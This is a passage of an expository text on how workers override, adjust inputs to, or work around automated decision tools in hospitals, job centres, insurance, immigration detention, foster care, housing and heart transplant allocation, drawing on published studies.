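Hospitals have the fullest record of overrides, because prescribing software logs the alerts and what doctors do next. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies from 2000 to early 2019. Average override rates ranged from 46.2 to 96.2 per cent. In most of the studies, pharmacists or doctors also judged whether the overrides were appropriate, usually by checking the stated reasons against guidelines and the patients' charts. They considered between 29.4 and 100 per cent of overrides appropriate. The review gives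 these ranges for the main types of alert:

| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63.4–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56.3–95.6% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–96.8% | 43.9–88.8% |
| Older patients | 2.1–87.1% | 14.3–57% |
| Kidney function | 74.4–97.1% | 27–87.5% |

The range for kidney alerts should start lower, since one of the listed studies found only 12 per cent of those overrides appropriate.

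Doctors were mostly right to override allergy alerts, often because the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction or the allergy record was wrong. Overrides of drug interaction alerts are much harder to interpret. In one intensive care study, doctors overrode about 87 per cent of these alerts and reviewers judged none of the overrides appropriate. In another study from around the same time, doctors overrode 92 per cent and reviewers judged 82 per cent of the overrides appropriate. The override rates were similar, so the difference in the reviewers' judgements must come from the alerts, the patients or the reviewers' criteria. Only five of the 23 studies looked at harm to patients, and all five reported more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides.

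At the London hospital, staff overrode 77 of 119 alerts, or 65 per cent. (The paper's abstract gives 69 per cent of 199 alerts, but its text and tables support the smaller figures.) They overrode 80 per cent of alerts during ward rounds and 51 per cent at other times. Most of this difference came from the blood-clot alert, which they overrode 14 times out of 15 on rounds and 6 times out of 19 otherwise. Doctors said they did the clotting assessments in the afternoon, and the round moved on to the next patient before they could complete one. In many of these cases, therefore, doctors were postponing the assessment rather than disagreeing with it. Bell and colleagues did not check whether the overrides were clinically sound.

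### What a high override rate can mean

Suppose a system shows 100 alerts, ten of which matter. A careful doctor reads them all, acts on the ten and overrides the rest. This doctor's override rate is 90 per cent, and every override is appropriate. A careless doctor dismisses all 100 without reading them. This doctor's override rate is 100 per cent, and 90 per cent of the overrides are still appropriate, because 90 of the alerts did not matter. The two doctors have similar figures, although the careless one missed every alert that mattered.

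To tell the two doctors apart, the hospital would need to know what share of the important alerts each one acted on. Neither the override rate nor the share of appropriate overrides shows this. Both doctors also use a badly designed system, since nine out of ten of its alerts are useless. A high override rate can reflect good judgement, bad alerts or inattention, and often reflects some of each.

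Bad alerts can also cause inattention. Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less to alerts after receiving too many of them. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) points out that people use the term for two mechanisms. One is cognitive overload, in which clinicians get more information than they have the time or attention to sort through. The other is desensitisation, in which an alert loses its effect as people get used to it. An overloaded clinician needs fewer useless alerts and perhaps simpler work, while a desensitised one might respond to an alert that looks new.

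Ancker and colleagues tested both explanations on the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, these clinicians received almost 1.3 million reminders about matters such as vaccines and cancer screening, as well as 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts. Clinicians who averaged one more reminder per visit were 30 per cent less likely to accept any given reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10 per cent for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that the clinician had already received about the same patient that year.

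These results fit overload better than desensitisation. Acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, although the researchers could follow only six reminders and 46 clinicians. More surprisingly, the number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference to acceptance. More than a quarter of reminders were repeats. Cutting these could reduce overload, but some are useful because the clinician may have been wrong to dismiss the reminder the first time.

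Running late on a particular day may affect whether doctors accept alerts more than a heavy workload over a year does. In *A survey of factors affecting clinician acceptance of clinical decision support*, Sittig, Krall and colleagues (2006) surveyed primary care doctors in the north-western United States who worked for Kaiser Permanente, a health care organisation. Of the 110 who replied, 80 per cent said they were less likely to accept alerts when behind schedule, and 84 per cent said they ran 20 minutes or more behind at least some of the time. However, doctors who were often late did not report accepting fewer alerts than their colleagues, so the effect may be smaller than the doctors believed.

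Doctors also seem to be selective. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports that doctors in a Seoul emergency department overrode 57 per cent of alerts for the most urgent patients and 69 per cent for the least urgent. Senior doctors, who might be expected to need the alerts least, overrode 56 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for doctors in training. The software displayed its warnings within the order form, and a doctor could ignore one by carrying on with the order. This is closer to discounting than to a formal override, and the researchers worked out afterwards which warnings had changed nothing. Ignoring a warning took almost no effort, yet the overall rate of 64 per cent was lower than in many hospitals whose alerts interrupt the doctor. The comparison is rough, but it gives little support to the idea that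 making alerts harder to dismiss will make doctors follow them.

### After the override

An override may also hide some influence that the system had on the user. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied an alert for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure, which they had tested in a randomised trial at 15 American primary care clinics. The alert appeared when a doctor opened the patient's chart and recommended starting or increasing a blood pressure drug, with orders for the drug and a blood test already ticked. To continue, the doctor had to accept the alert, defer it or override it with a reason from a list.

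The alert appeared 1,243 times during the year-long trial. Doctors overrode it 59.6 per cent of the time and deferred it another 14.6 per cent. Their most common reasons for overriding it were that they would repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient. All three are sensible steps before prescribing, but the alert came at the start of the visit, before doctors had a chance to take them.

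Accepting the alert did not complete an order either, because the doctor still had to sign it. Doctors used the alert to order the blood test 28.2 per cent of the time and signed 32.5 per cent of those orders, so only about 9 per cent of alerts led directly to a signed order.

These override figures understate the alert's effect. In the trial, patients received the recommended treatment or tests in 49.9 per cent of cases when their doctors saw the alerts, compared with 34.6 per cent in a comparison group whose doctors did not. Samal and colleagues infer that some doctors followed the suggestion outside the alert.

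Deferring the alert was easier than overriding it, because doctors could click "remind me next visit" without giving a reason. In 18 of the 182 deferrals, the doctor deferred the alert again at a later visit. Samal and colleagues think these doctors may have been too busy to act, but may also have deferred to avoid giving a reason. Forcing doctors to respond also seems to have led some to order drugs by mistake through the alert, and in four cases patients reported the resulting error in their medication records.

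### Polish job centres

In Polish job centres, overriding the profiling software took more effort than agreeing with it. The software, introduced in 2014, sorted unemployed people into three profiles according to their supposed employment potential. Eight of the 24 answers it used came from existing records, and a counsellor interviewed the person and entered the other 16. The profile determined what help a person could apply for. About a third of people were assigned the third profile, which excluded them from most regular programmes, and nobody could appeal against a profile.

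Counsellors could change the profile the system assigned, but they rarely did. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018) cites early ministry figures showing that 49.3 per cent of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, but that counsellors had changed only 0.58 per cent of all profiles. To change a profile, a counsellor had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect. A warning highlighted in green also reminded counsellors that the system recorded every change.

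Counsellors had little time to write justifications. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. The average interview lasted 5.2 minutes in December 2014, and most interviews the following year took no more than four minutes. A justification that took two and a half minutes to write would have made the average interview about 50% longer.

Ministry guidance also presented the override mainly as a protection against dishonest claimants. Training materials told counsellors they could change a profile if a claimant's attitude did not seem to match their answers. The ministry advised counsellors not to show claimants the list of possible answers, and some claimants the researchers interviewed did not know which profile they had. Anyone the formula wrongly placed in the third profile therefore depended on a counsellor to notice the mistake and take the trouble to correct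 it.

Staff had reasons other than trust in the system to override it so rarely. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article from a non-profit that studies automated decisions, reports that staff lacked time to consider cases in detail and feared repercussions if a supervisor later questioned a change. In an official evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted the system changed.

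Counsellors could also influence a profile less visibly, through the answers they chose to record. In *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (2022), Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska attribute the rarity of overrides partly to such hidden practices and partly to policy and working conditions. *How Context Matters* (2025) adds professional factors and the technology itself, and argues that earlier research focused too much on the mental limitations that make people over-rely on automated systems. Automation bias may still have contributed, since a counsellor with four minutes per person could easily accept a wrong profile without noticing the error. The override figures don't show whether counsellors missed such errors or noticed them and left the profile unchanged.

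Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the system in 2018 because the government, rather than parliament, had decided what data it could use. The government withdrew the system the following year.

### A target for nursing-home stays

Managers can discourage overrides without changing the software. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth Group, managed nursing-home care for patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public insurance programme for older people. Its nH Predict algorithm estimated a patient's discharge date by comparing their diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of 6 million patients, according to *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2024).

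Ross and Herman, reporters for the health news outlet STAT, described a patient who the algorithm had predicted would stay 16.6 days. A NaviHealth medical director cited that estimate and said the patient no longer met Medicare's coverage criteria. Two days later, the patient received a payment denial.

NaviHealth called the predicted length of a nursing-home stay a guide, but STAT obtained documents that set targets for following it. In 2022 the company told case managers to keep stays within 3 per cent of the predicted days, and in 2023 it narrowed this to 1 per cent, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Case managers who missed the target faced discipline or dismissal. One told STAT that the company had fired her for missing it and for falling behind with paperwork.

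One per cent of 16.6 days is about four hours, so a case manager who gave this patient even one extra day would have been well outside the margin. The company may instead have applied the margin to an average over many patients, since STAT's Online Journalism Awards summary of its series *Denied by AI* calls this an "overall target". A case manager with 100 such patients would then have had about 17 extra days in total. If one patient needed three more weeks, others would have had to leave early to make up the difference.

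NaviHealth told KFF Health News that the algorithm did not make coverage decisions and that its predictions "are estimates only". After a lawsuit in November 2023, UnitedHealth also denied using it for coverage decisions, telling Healthcare Dive that these depended on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. The denials are compatible with the reported targets, because an employer can call a prediction advisory and still punish staff who depart from it. STAT's evidence, which comes from internal documents and employees' accounts, shows the pressure on case managers more clearly than the number of stays they would otherwise have extended.

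### A tool that stopped recommending release

ICE officers began using a risk assessment tool in 2013 and overrode nearly 22 per cent of its recommendations in the first year. In 2014 ICE changed what the tool could recommend but still let officers override it. The override rate then fell to 7.6 per cent, according to a government review cited in Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*. So an agency can reduce overrides by adjusting a tool to agree with its staff, whether or not their decisions are right.

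Until June 2017, ICE's risk assessment tool could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. ICE then removed the release recommendation, saying it wanted to align its processes with a presidential order on border security, according to Government Executive's *Border Agents Hacked Their 'Risk Assessment' System To Recommend Detention* (2018). *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions before and after the change and found that releases fell from about 10 per cent to about 5 per cent of all decisions. Officers followed the tool's detention recommendations only slightly less often than before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against its advice.

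Officers could still release people, but the change made this harder. Previously, officers who wanted to release a low-risk person could often agree with the tool. After the change, they had to explain why they disagreed and risk being overruled, unless the tool referred the case to a supervisor. Because the change was sudden, it is a likely cause of the fall in releases, although political pressure for more detention may also have made supervisors stricter.

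The officers' position in the organisation probably mattered too. *Risk Assessment as Policy* contrasts ICE officers, who answer to supervisors, with the independent judges who set bail in criminal cases. The Pennsylvania judges who dismissed their sentencing tool as useless did not answer to supervisors either.

Supervisors did not always override the tool to correct its mistakes. *The Human Factor* finds that how often they disagreed with the tool varied with the electoral cycle, and describes this pattern as a "political business cycle" in punitive bias. An approaching election does not make a detainee more dangerous or more likely to flee, so at least some of these overrides had little to do with the facts of the case.

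### Making an override usable

Workers need enough time to disagree with an automated system, at a point when they can act. The London doctors were far more likely to complete the blood-clot assessment outside ward rounds, so the hospital could show the alert in the afternoon, when they normally did this work. Telling Polish counsellors they could change a profile would not have given them time to justify the change, so job centres would have needed longer interviews or a shorter form.

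The person who sees the output also needs the authority to act on it. On the London ward rounds, senior doctors usually decided what to prescribe and junior staff entered the orders. The junior staff therefore saw the alerts but had little time or standing to reopen the decision, while the senior doctors were often unaware of them. In the kidney-disease trial, some doctors overrode the alert because another doctor was responsible for the patient's care. Sending the alert to the responsible doctor would have been more useful than asking the doctor who overrode it for a reason.

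Organisations should not penalise workers merely for disagreeing with an automated system. They can still read a sample of override cases and check whether the reasons are sound, which catches careless overrides without discouraging justified ones. A limit on the total number of overrides, or a target for staying close to a prediction, penalises both kinds, and an unstated expectation like the one in Allegheny County can have the same effect.

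It is less clear whether workers should always have to give a reason for an override. Bell and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that this requirement makes doctors reconsider dangerous orders and helps designers improve the alerts. Their own interviews suggest that the requirement can also break a doctor's concentration and delay urgent medicines. A compromise could be to require a reason only when a mistaken override could cause serious harm, which would exclude many routine reminders.

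A reviewer may learn very little from a reason, even a compulsory one. In the kidney-disease trial, one doctor entered only "x". Other comments recorded that a patient had previously had a dangerous reaction to the recommended type of drug or did not have kidney disease. Designers could use comments like these to correct a patient's record or the alert's rules. ICE also required explanations, but a government audit, *ICE's Risk Classification Assessment Process Was Not Consistently Used*, recommended a formal policy on how officers should document their reasons for departing from the tool.

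Someone also has to read the reasons and be able to change the system. Poland's labour ministry produced a report in 2014 on why profiles had changed, but counsellors had changed only about one in 170, so their written reasons covered very few of the cases in which they might have disagreed. Kaiser Permanente did more with its doctors' complaints. Partly because of the survey, its managers in the region switched off all health maintenance reminders, reviewed the rules behind them and introduced improved versions several weeks later.

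## Changing the inputs to change the result

Workers can enter or alter data so that an automated system returns the result they think is right. Polish job counsellors, for example, could do this through the answers they recorded. Unlike an override, input adjustment leaves a record in which the worker and the system appear to agree. It is most attractive to workers who have no override or expect trouble for using one, but it works only if they control some of the data.

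### A needs assessment that set foster parents' pay

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) describes a two-year ethnography of a private non-profit agency in Wisconsin that managed foster care cases under contract to the state. Saxena observed 80 of the agency's meetings and interviewed 20 staff, 17 of whom had at least seven years' experience.

The state required the agency to use an algorithm built on the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths assessment (CANS), which has 104 items in eight areas. CANS was originally designed to help the people around a child describe the child's needs in the same terms, so that they could plan care together. The algorithm instead used the answers to recommend mental health services, set the child's level of foster care (from 1 to 5, with better-trained foster parents at the higher levels) and calculate how much the state would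 pay the foster parents. Policymakers expected this to distribute money fairly and to cut costs over time, since good care would reduce children's needs.

A caseworker completed the assessment within 30 days of a child's arrival or move and again every six months. Much of the evidence came from the foster parents, whose pay depended on the score. The assessment covered only the child's behaviour over the past 30 days, so a caseworker who knew that trouble was coming had nowhere to record it.

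### One raised score

A staff member who advised on long-term placements said that one child at the agency went into "manic depression" every year around the holidays. Each time, one of the foster parents had to give up their job to provide full-time care. The staff knew this would happen but could not record it in CANS, so, the staff member said, "we edit scores in anticipation for these upcoming needs".

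Suppose this child's assessment falls in early November, when the child is well. Accurate answers would show few problems and produce a low payment for the next six months. The caseworker instead describes how the child will probably be doing in December. The software then recommends more mental health services and a higher level of care, and raises the payment. With the extra money, a foster parent can afford to stop working, and the child stays in the same home.

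If these foster parents lack the training for the higher level of care, though, the recommendation is a reason to move the child, which the caseworker wanted to avoid. The caseworker has to raise the score enough to change the payment without drawing attention to the placement. Knowing how far to go takes experience, and Saxena and Guha found that senior caseworkers taught new ones how to obtain higher payments "without raising any red flags".

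The November answers then stay in the state's database. Anyone who reads the file later will wrongly conclude that the child was seriously unwell that month, and will find nothing about the yearly pattern, which a new foster parent would most need to know. If the caseworker enters accurate answers in May, the child will seem to have recovered, perhaps because of the services, and the payment will fall, but if the caseworker repeats the high answers, the services will seem to have failed. A clinical therapist at the agency objected that people were already comparing a child's CANS scores at two points and making a decision if they saw no improvement.

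### Different motives, identical data

In the holiday case, the caseworker corrected for context that the assessment missed. Caseworkers also changed scores to get scarce help for a child, even when they had no reason to misjudge the child's current needs. Wisconsin had too few good foster homes, staff thought the basic payment was too low, and children who move repeatedly tend to do worse. By raising the payment, a higher score could keep foster parents from giving up. It could also offset a perverse feature of the formula, which cut the payment when a child improved. One supervisor said that foster parents who worked hard to give a child a normal social life got half as much as others who made no effort.

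Staff also lowered scores. The algorithm might recommend a residential care centre for a child with severe needs when the centres had hardly any openings. Staff then changed the answers so that the child could go to a group home or foster home, even if it was poorly equipped to care for them. This found the child a bed but hid the shortage, because the child's recorded needs in the database now matched the placement.

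Other changes served somebody's interests. A supervisor described foster parents who had received $1,500 for one child, treated it as their standard rate and demanded the same for the next. Case managers felt pressure to score the new child accordingly. Professionals can have interests of their own. An earlier study that Saxena and Guha cite found that therapists, who earned money from the services they recommended, detected more needs with CANS than caseworkers, for whom every need meant another appointment to arrange. (The therapists also had medical training, so they may simply have been better at spotting problems.)

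Three caseworkers might each report severe mood problems in a child who is currently calm. One might expect a crisis next month, another might fear that the foster parents will quit without more money, and the third might want to end an argument with a foster parent about the rate. All three entries would look the same in the database as an entry for a child who really is severely depressed, and would lead to the same payment. The agency's data specialists knew of cases in which the payment kept rising because people were gaming the algorithm, but it would also keep rising for a child who was steadily getting worse.

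Even the caseworker may be unable to separate the motives, since paying foster parents more to keep a placement stable also benefits the foster parents. A programme director rejected the word "gaming". She saw CANS as policy, and her staff's job as interpreting and bending policy to make it work for people. Saxena and Guha largely agree and call the practice "repair work". That description fits the holiday case well but the $1,500 demand badly. Under Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk's narrower definition, the $1,500 case would not even be a workaround, because the foster parent's goal differs from the one the assessment serves. Saxena and Guha do not estimate how many scores staff changed for any of these reasons.

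### Points for housing

Homelessness services in the United States and Canada have used a similar score to ration housing. The most common tool has been the Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT), a survey that staff complete with a client. Each adverse answer adds one point, up to 17, according to *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2023). *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) reports that Los Angeles, before revising its system, gave people who scored 8 or more priority for permanent supportive housing, which combines an affordable home with help from a case manager, starting with the highest scores.

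A person with 7 points was one answer away from the priority group, and staff could verify few of the answers. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reproduces questions such as whether the person sells prescribed painkillers, exchanges sex for money, shares needles or has been attacked since becoming homeless. A worker who wanted to help could hint at which answers counted, or interpret an ambiguous reply in the person's favor.

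A survey given honestly could also produce too low a score, because many people would deny to a stranger with a form that they sell drugs. If a worker repeated the survey a month later, after gaining the client's trust, more accurate answers might raise the score, but the data would look the same if the worker had coached the client.

It is unclear how often either happened, and the research on the VI-SPDAT mostly concerns its other weaknesses. White clients in Los Angeles tended to score higher than others, and the survey did not accurately measure how vulnerable people were. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024) reports that Allegheny County analysed its own data in 2018 and found that the scores did not significantly predict who would return to homelessness services. Adjusted answers could contribute to such results, but so could embarrassment, misunderstanding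 or badly chosen questions.

Allegheny County has since replaced the survey with its own tool. Los Angeles revised the questions and now uses the score only to decide who is eligible, not to rank people. This removes the reward for extra points above the threshold, but reaching the threshold matters as much as before. The city in *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (2025) avoided such scores because the people it consulted found them biased. Its staff assess needs continuously as they get to know a client, so they can revise early answers as a normal part of their work.

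### Treating a patient to raise their priority

Transplant doctors can change an input without recording anything false, because they can change the patient's treatment. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) runs the American waiting list for donor hearts. In October 2018 it replaced three priority levels for adults with six, of which status 1 is the most urgent. A patient's status depends largely on the drugs or devices that support their heart. James and Smith (2024), in *Bridging Over Troubled Waters*, point out that doctors can treat the same failing heart with drugs, a temporary pump or a long-term pump, and that their choice strongly affects the patient's place on the list.

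The main concern became the balloon pump, a device that doctors thread into the aorta, where it inflates and deflates to help the heart move blood. It is easier to insert than most other devices that qualify a patient for status 2. Commenters on the draft rules warned in 2016 that this would encourage doctors to use the pump to get patients that status. OPTN's ethics committee raised the general problem again in *Manipulation of the Organ Allocation System Waitlist Priority*, published four months before the rules took effect.

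The use of balloon pumps then rose steeply. Carmack (2023), in *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements*, a briefing paper for OPTN's board, reports that the share of patients with a pump at the time of transplant rose from 13 per cent before the change to nearly 40 per cent afterwards. Annual figures from Colvin, Smith and colleagues, in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, imply a lower peak of about 28 per cent in 2021, still a large increase.

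The share of heart recipients with balloon pumps would have risen even if doctors had not changed any treatments, because the new rules moved patients with pumps up the list. But there are signs that doctors changed their behaviour as well. James and Smith cite a study which found that transplant centres listed more patients with balloon pumps and fewer on drugs after the change, and that the patients' characteristics alone did not explain the shift. When OPTN drafted the rules, patients with balloon pumps died on the waiting list about as often as others who would qualify for status 2. By 2022 their death rate was closer to that of status 3, which is consistent with doctors starting to use the pumps on less sick patients.

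Unlike a false answer in CANS, a record of a balloon pump is accurate. But the pump has become a less reliable sign of how ill the patient is, and a patient who gets one without needing it undergoes an unnecessary invasive procedure.

In response, OPTN has since September 2025 required doctors who want status 2 for a patient with a balloon pump to show that heart-strengthening drugs first failed to stabilise the patient. There are exceptions for emergencies and for dangerous heart rhythms caused by the drugs. By Carmack's figures, between 65 and 83 per cent of 2,206 earlier balloon pump listings would not have met this requirement. That probably overstates how many of the pumps were unnecessary, since the old rule did not require doctors to try the drugs first.

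The committee behind the new rule also applied it to other pumps that doctors insert through a blood vessel, because it expected doctors to switch devices. Doctors were already switching. In 2024, 974 adults received a heart transplant while supported only by an Impella, a small pump of this type, compared with 716 supported only by a balloon pump.

### Asking for an exception

Transplant centres can also formally request an exception to the rules, arguing that a patient's case is as urgent as those of others who meet the criteria for a higher status. This works much like an override, and it leaves a written argument that a regional board of transplant professionals can judge. However, the patient gets the higher status as soon as the centre submits the request, before the board reviews it.

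Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests*, examined 32,714 requests for 11,508 adults between October 2018 and May 2025. The boards approved 96.9 per cent of them. A request typically took three days to reach the board, and by then 26 per cent of the patients had received a heart. The boards later denied the requests of 174 of these patients, too late to affect their transplants.

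If 163 of those 174 patients had kept their ordinary status, the donor hearts they received could have gone to other candidates. The 163 patients overtook 11,374 candidates, at most 163 of whom could have received these hearts. About 1.4 per cent of the candidates overtaken died or became too ill for a transplant within six weeks, and about a third received a different donor heart.

Exceptions may still be justified in most cases. *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* found that exception patients in statuses 1 and 2 died less often on the waiting list than patients who met the standard criteria, but much more often than patients in lower statuses. It concluded that their status was roughly right. But exceptions are meant for unusual patients, and *Variability in Status 1 Exception Practices and Candidate Outcomes* reports that they accounted for more than half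 of the listings in status 1, the top group, in 2024.

Ahn and colleagues want the boards to review requests before the status changes. A short delay might cause few deaths, since only about 1 per cent of patients died or deteriorated too far for a transplant before their requests reached the board. But these patients already had the higher status, and many left the list quickly because they received a heart. Patients waiting without that status could face a greater risk. The evidence from liver transplantation is somewhat reassuring. A national board reviews many liver requests in advance, and its introduction shortened decision times and lowered approval rates without affecting deaths on the waiting list.

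### What happens to the records

In Wisconsin, exaggerated CANS scores sent some children to therapy they did not need, at the expense of an underfunded system. The scores also no longer described the children reliably. The agency could not easily study the damage because it had to enter its data in a state system and could not download them for its own analysis.

Comparing risk scores with case notes might help detect adjusted scores. Saxena, Repaci and colleagues (2022) made this comparison in *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, using data on 2,000 child welfare cases in Washington state. Caseworkers wrote notes and rated each family on the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, a form that more than 30 states have adopted. Earlier researchers had turned the risks in the notes into numerical codes, so Saxena and colleagues could check whether the notes and ratings agreed.

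The case notes and the ratings on the form often disagreed. When the notes described an unsafe home, the rating for that item was "no risk" in 31.5 per cent of cases. When they described economic hardship, it was "no risk" in 27.2 per cent. Some ratings were instead higher than the notes suggested. In 45.4 per cent of cases where the notes indicated that a child could protect themselves, the form showed at least moderate risk.

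These figures do not show that anyone adjusted the ratings. The risk may have changed between the two entries, the caseworker may have misremembered, or the form may not have had room for what mattered. A caseworker might also record sexual abuse on the form and then write in the notes that the child was no longer at risk because a parent had acted to protect them. A mismatch between notes and scores can have so many innocent causes that an auditor could not treat it as evidence of manipulation.

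Developers nevertheless train new models on records like these. *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies*, for example, used people's VI-SPDAT answers to work out how a housing system should allocate its places. Adjusted data can mislead such a model in a predictable way. Suppose 100 foster children have scores that indicate severe need, but caseworkers raised 40 of those scores. Suppose also that placements break down for half of the children with severe needs and a tenth of the others. The breakdown rate in the whole group is then

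0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%.

A model trained on these records would estimate a 34 per cent risk for a child whose true risk is 50 per cent. The children with the greatest needs would look safer than they are, and an agency that relied on the model might give them less help. If the higher payments prevented some breakdowns, the estimate would be even lower.

Assessment scores can be poor predictors in any case. Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, trained models to predict whether children would return to their parents. The best model that used only assessment scores was right 86.4 per cent of the time, mainly because most children did return. It identified only 16.7 per cent of the cases in which they did not. Its data came from a questionnaire on which parents rated their own attitudes to parenting, and parents who want their children back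 have a reason to give reassuring answers. Moon and colleagues did not test whether this happened. The 16.7 per cent also rests on few cases, because that model's dataset had only 145 records.

When a score decides who gets something scarce, changing the inputs to raise one person's score pushes back others who never appear in the altered record. People whose caseworker is new, honest or too busy to help them are the most likely to lose out. Among heart transplant centres, the share of patients with an exception request ranged from none to all, so a patient's priority depended partly on which centre listed them. Transplants for patients in status 4, many of them on long-term heart pumps, fell from 737 in 2020 to 490 in 2024, and Colvin and colleagues note concerns that these patients wait too long. But deaths on the whole adult waiting list have stayed roughly level since 2019, so any harm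 has fallen on particular groups and doesn't show in the total.

### Hiding how the tool works

Allegheny County tried to prevent manipulation of the AFST by keeping staff from learning how the tool worked, so its screeners re-ran it to find out how it behaved. By contrast, caseworkers using CANS could see every item, and Saxena and Guha conclude that this transparency encouraged manipulation.

Keeping the formula secret would probably not have prevented this, because caseworkers only had to know that greater needs brought more money. According to the supervisor who described them, the foster parents who demanded $1,500 had no understanding of CANS but still pressed for a higher score. Secrecy is more effective when the software draws on records that staff cannot easily alter, as the AFST mostly did. It is hardly an option for heart transplants, because doctors have to know the criteria to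 list a patient.

Secrecy also makes it harder for honest workers to judge a score, as it did in Allegheny County, and to explain it to a parent's lawyer or a judge. Transplant researchers have proposed a more open solution: using inputs that are hard to change at will. Ahn and colleagues favour an urgency score based mainly on five laboratory values. This would leave doctors less room to choose treatments strategically, although some devices would still count towards the score.

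### A tool that staff accepted

The Wisconsin agency also had a tool that its staff liked. The agency had developed this tool, Seven Essential Ingredients (7ei), itself, basing it on trauma-informed care, an approach that looks for the past harm behind a child's behaviour. A team met regularly to discuss each case and score seven areas, including the child's relationships, the support available to caregivers and the triggers for serious distress. The tool did not predict an outcome. Supervisors followed the scores over time, and a decline in one area led to a consultation with a clinical supervisor and a plan of action.

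The caseworker who expected a crisis every December could enter it in 7ei directly, because triggers had their own heading. The agency linked case notes to the scores, so later readers could see the reasons for a rating. Only one person on each team learned the detailed scoring rules and ran the meeting, which left the others free to talk about the family. One supervisor valued these conversations most, because they helped staff connect a child's current behaviour with earlier events.

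Saxena and Guha attribute the tool's acceptance to its fit with social work practice and to the agency's investment in training, supervision and meetings. It may have mattered just as much that no money was at stake. In their account, neither pay nor placement depended on a 7ei score, so nobody gained by exaggerating it. If the state had used 7ei to set payments, foster parents would have had the same reason to push for higher scores. Saxena and Guha also say the tool led to better outcomes for families, but their evidence is what staff said and did in meetings and interviews. They did not compare how children fared.

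Staff found 7ei less useful when someone else made the decision. Even if parents completed the recommended programmes and made their home safe, the district attorney's office might still oppose the child's return because of an old conviction. 7ei also did not replace CANS. The state still required a CANS assessment every six months and used it to set foster parents' pay, so the reasons for adjusting those scores remained.

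## Keeping separate records and acting outside the system

When workers cannot enter what they know into a system, or the system is too slow for the work, they may do part of the job outside it. Nurses, for example, write bed numbers on scraps of paper, read charts aloud to each other, or give a medicine first and record it later. Shadow records are the notes, spreadsheets and message threads that staff keep outside the official system to get the work done. Unlike adjusted inputs, they do not necessarily make the official data false, but they can leave it late or incomplete, and someone who reads only the official record may not notice.

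### Paper, memory and a colleague at the door

For *I know I shouldn't but …*, Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025) observed nurses during 91 shifts on six wards of two Australian teaching hospitals. The fieldwork took place well before publication. Both hospitals used electronic medication charts. A nurse was supposed to wheel a laptop cart to the bedside, check the patient and the medicine against the chart, and sign for each dose when giving it. The researchers mapped these steps for each hospital and then recorded where nurses departed from them.

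Many workarounds saved time. Nurses put the tablets for several patients into separate cups, marked each cup with a bed number written on an alcohol wipe or a piece of paper, and took the cups round together. Some put a second cup on top to stop the tablets spilling into another patient's cup. This made the round faster, but if patients had changed beds, a nurse could give them the wrong tablets.

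Other departures protected patients from infection. Nurses often left the cart outside the room of a patient with a resistant infection, because the cart could carry bacteria to the next room. Some printed the chart, used the printout in the room, threw it away there and signed for the medicines afterwards. A nurse who did this would miss any change made to the orders after printing the chart. In other cases a colleague stood at the door and read out the chart while the nurse prepared and gave the medicine. This took a second person's time, but the nurse worked from the current chart and someone else was listening.

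Some nurses also gave medicine before its scheduled time and recorded it later, because the software would not accept an early entry. Until they recorded it, the chart showed the dose as still due, and another nurse could have given it again. Nurses guarded against this by telling one another about early doses, which works only if the right colleague is on the ward.

Hospital staff coordinate much of their work through talk and temporary displays. *Workarounds in clinical support systems*, a book chapter on hospital software, summarises 2005 research which found that operating-room staff handled exceptions more through large whiteboards, conversation and watching one another than through information systems. The chapter notes that these methods leave the hospital with no lasting record of which workarounds staff used or how well they worked.

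How software displays a problem can also affect whether people hide it. At one Australian hospital, an overdue-medicine alert appeared beside the patient's name on the ward list, and anyone could find out which nurse was responsible. Nurses there described the alerts as signs of personal failure. At a second hospital, the alert appeared only when someone opened the patient's chart, and nurses generally treated it as a useful reminder. Nurses could clear an alert by recording the late medicine as "delayed", and some did. Nurses at the second hospital also shared patients as a team, so the alert's position may explain only part of the difference in attitudes.

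### Workarounds to barcode scanning

Many hospitals now have nurses at the bedside scan a barcode on the patient's wristband and another on the medicine. Software compares both with the prescription to confirm the "five rights": the right patient, medicine, dose, route and time.

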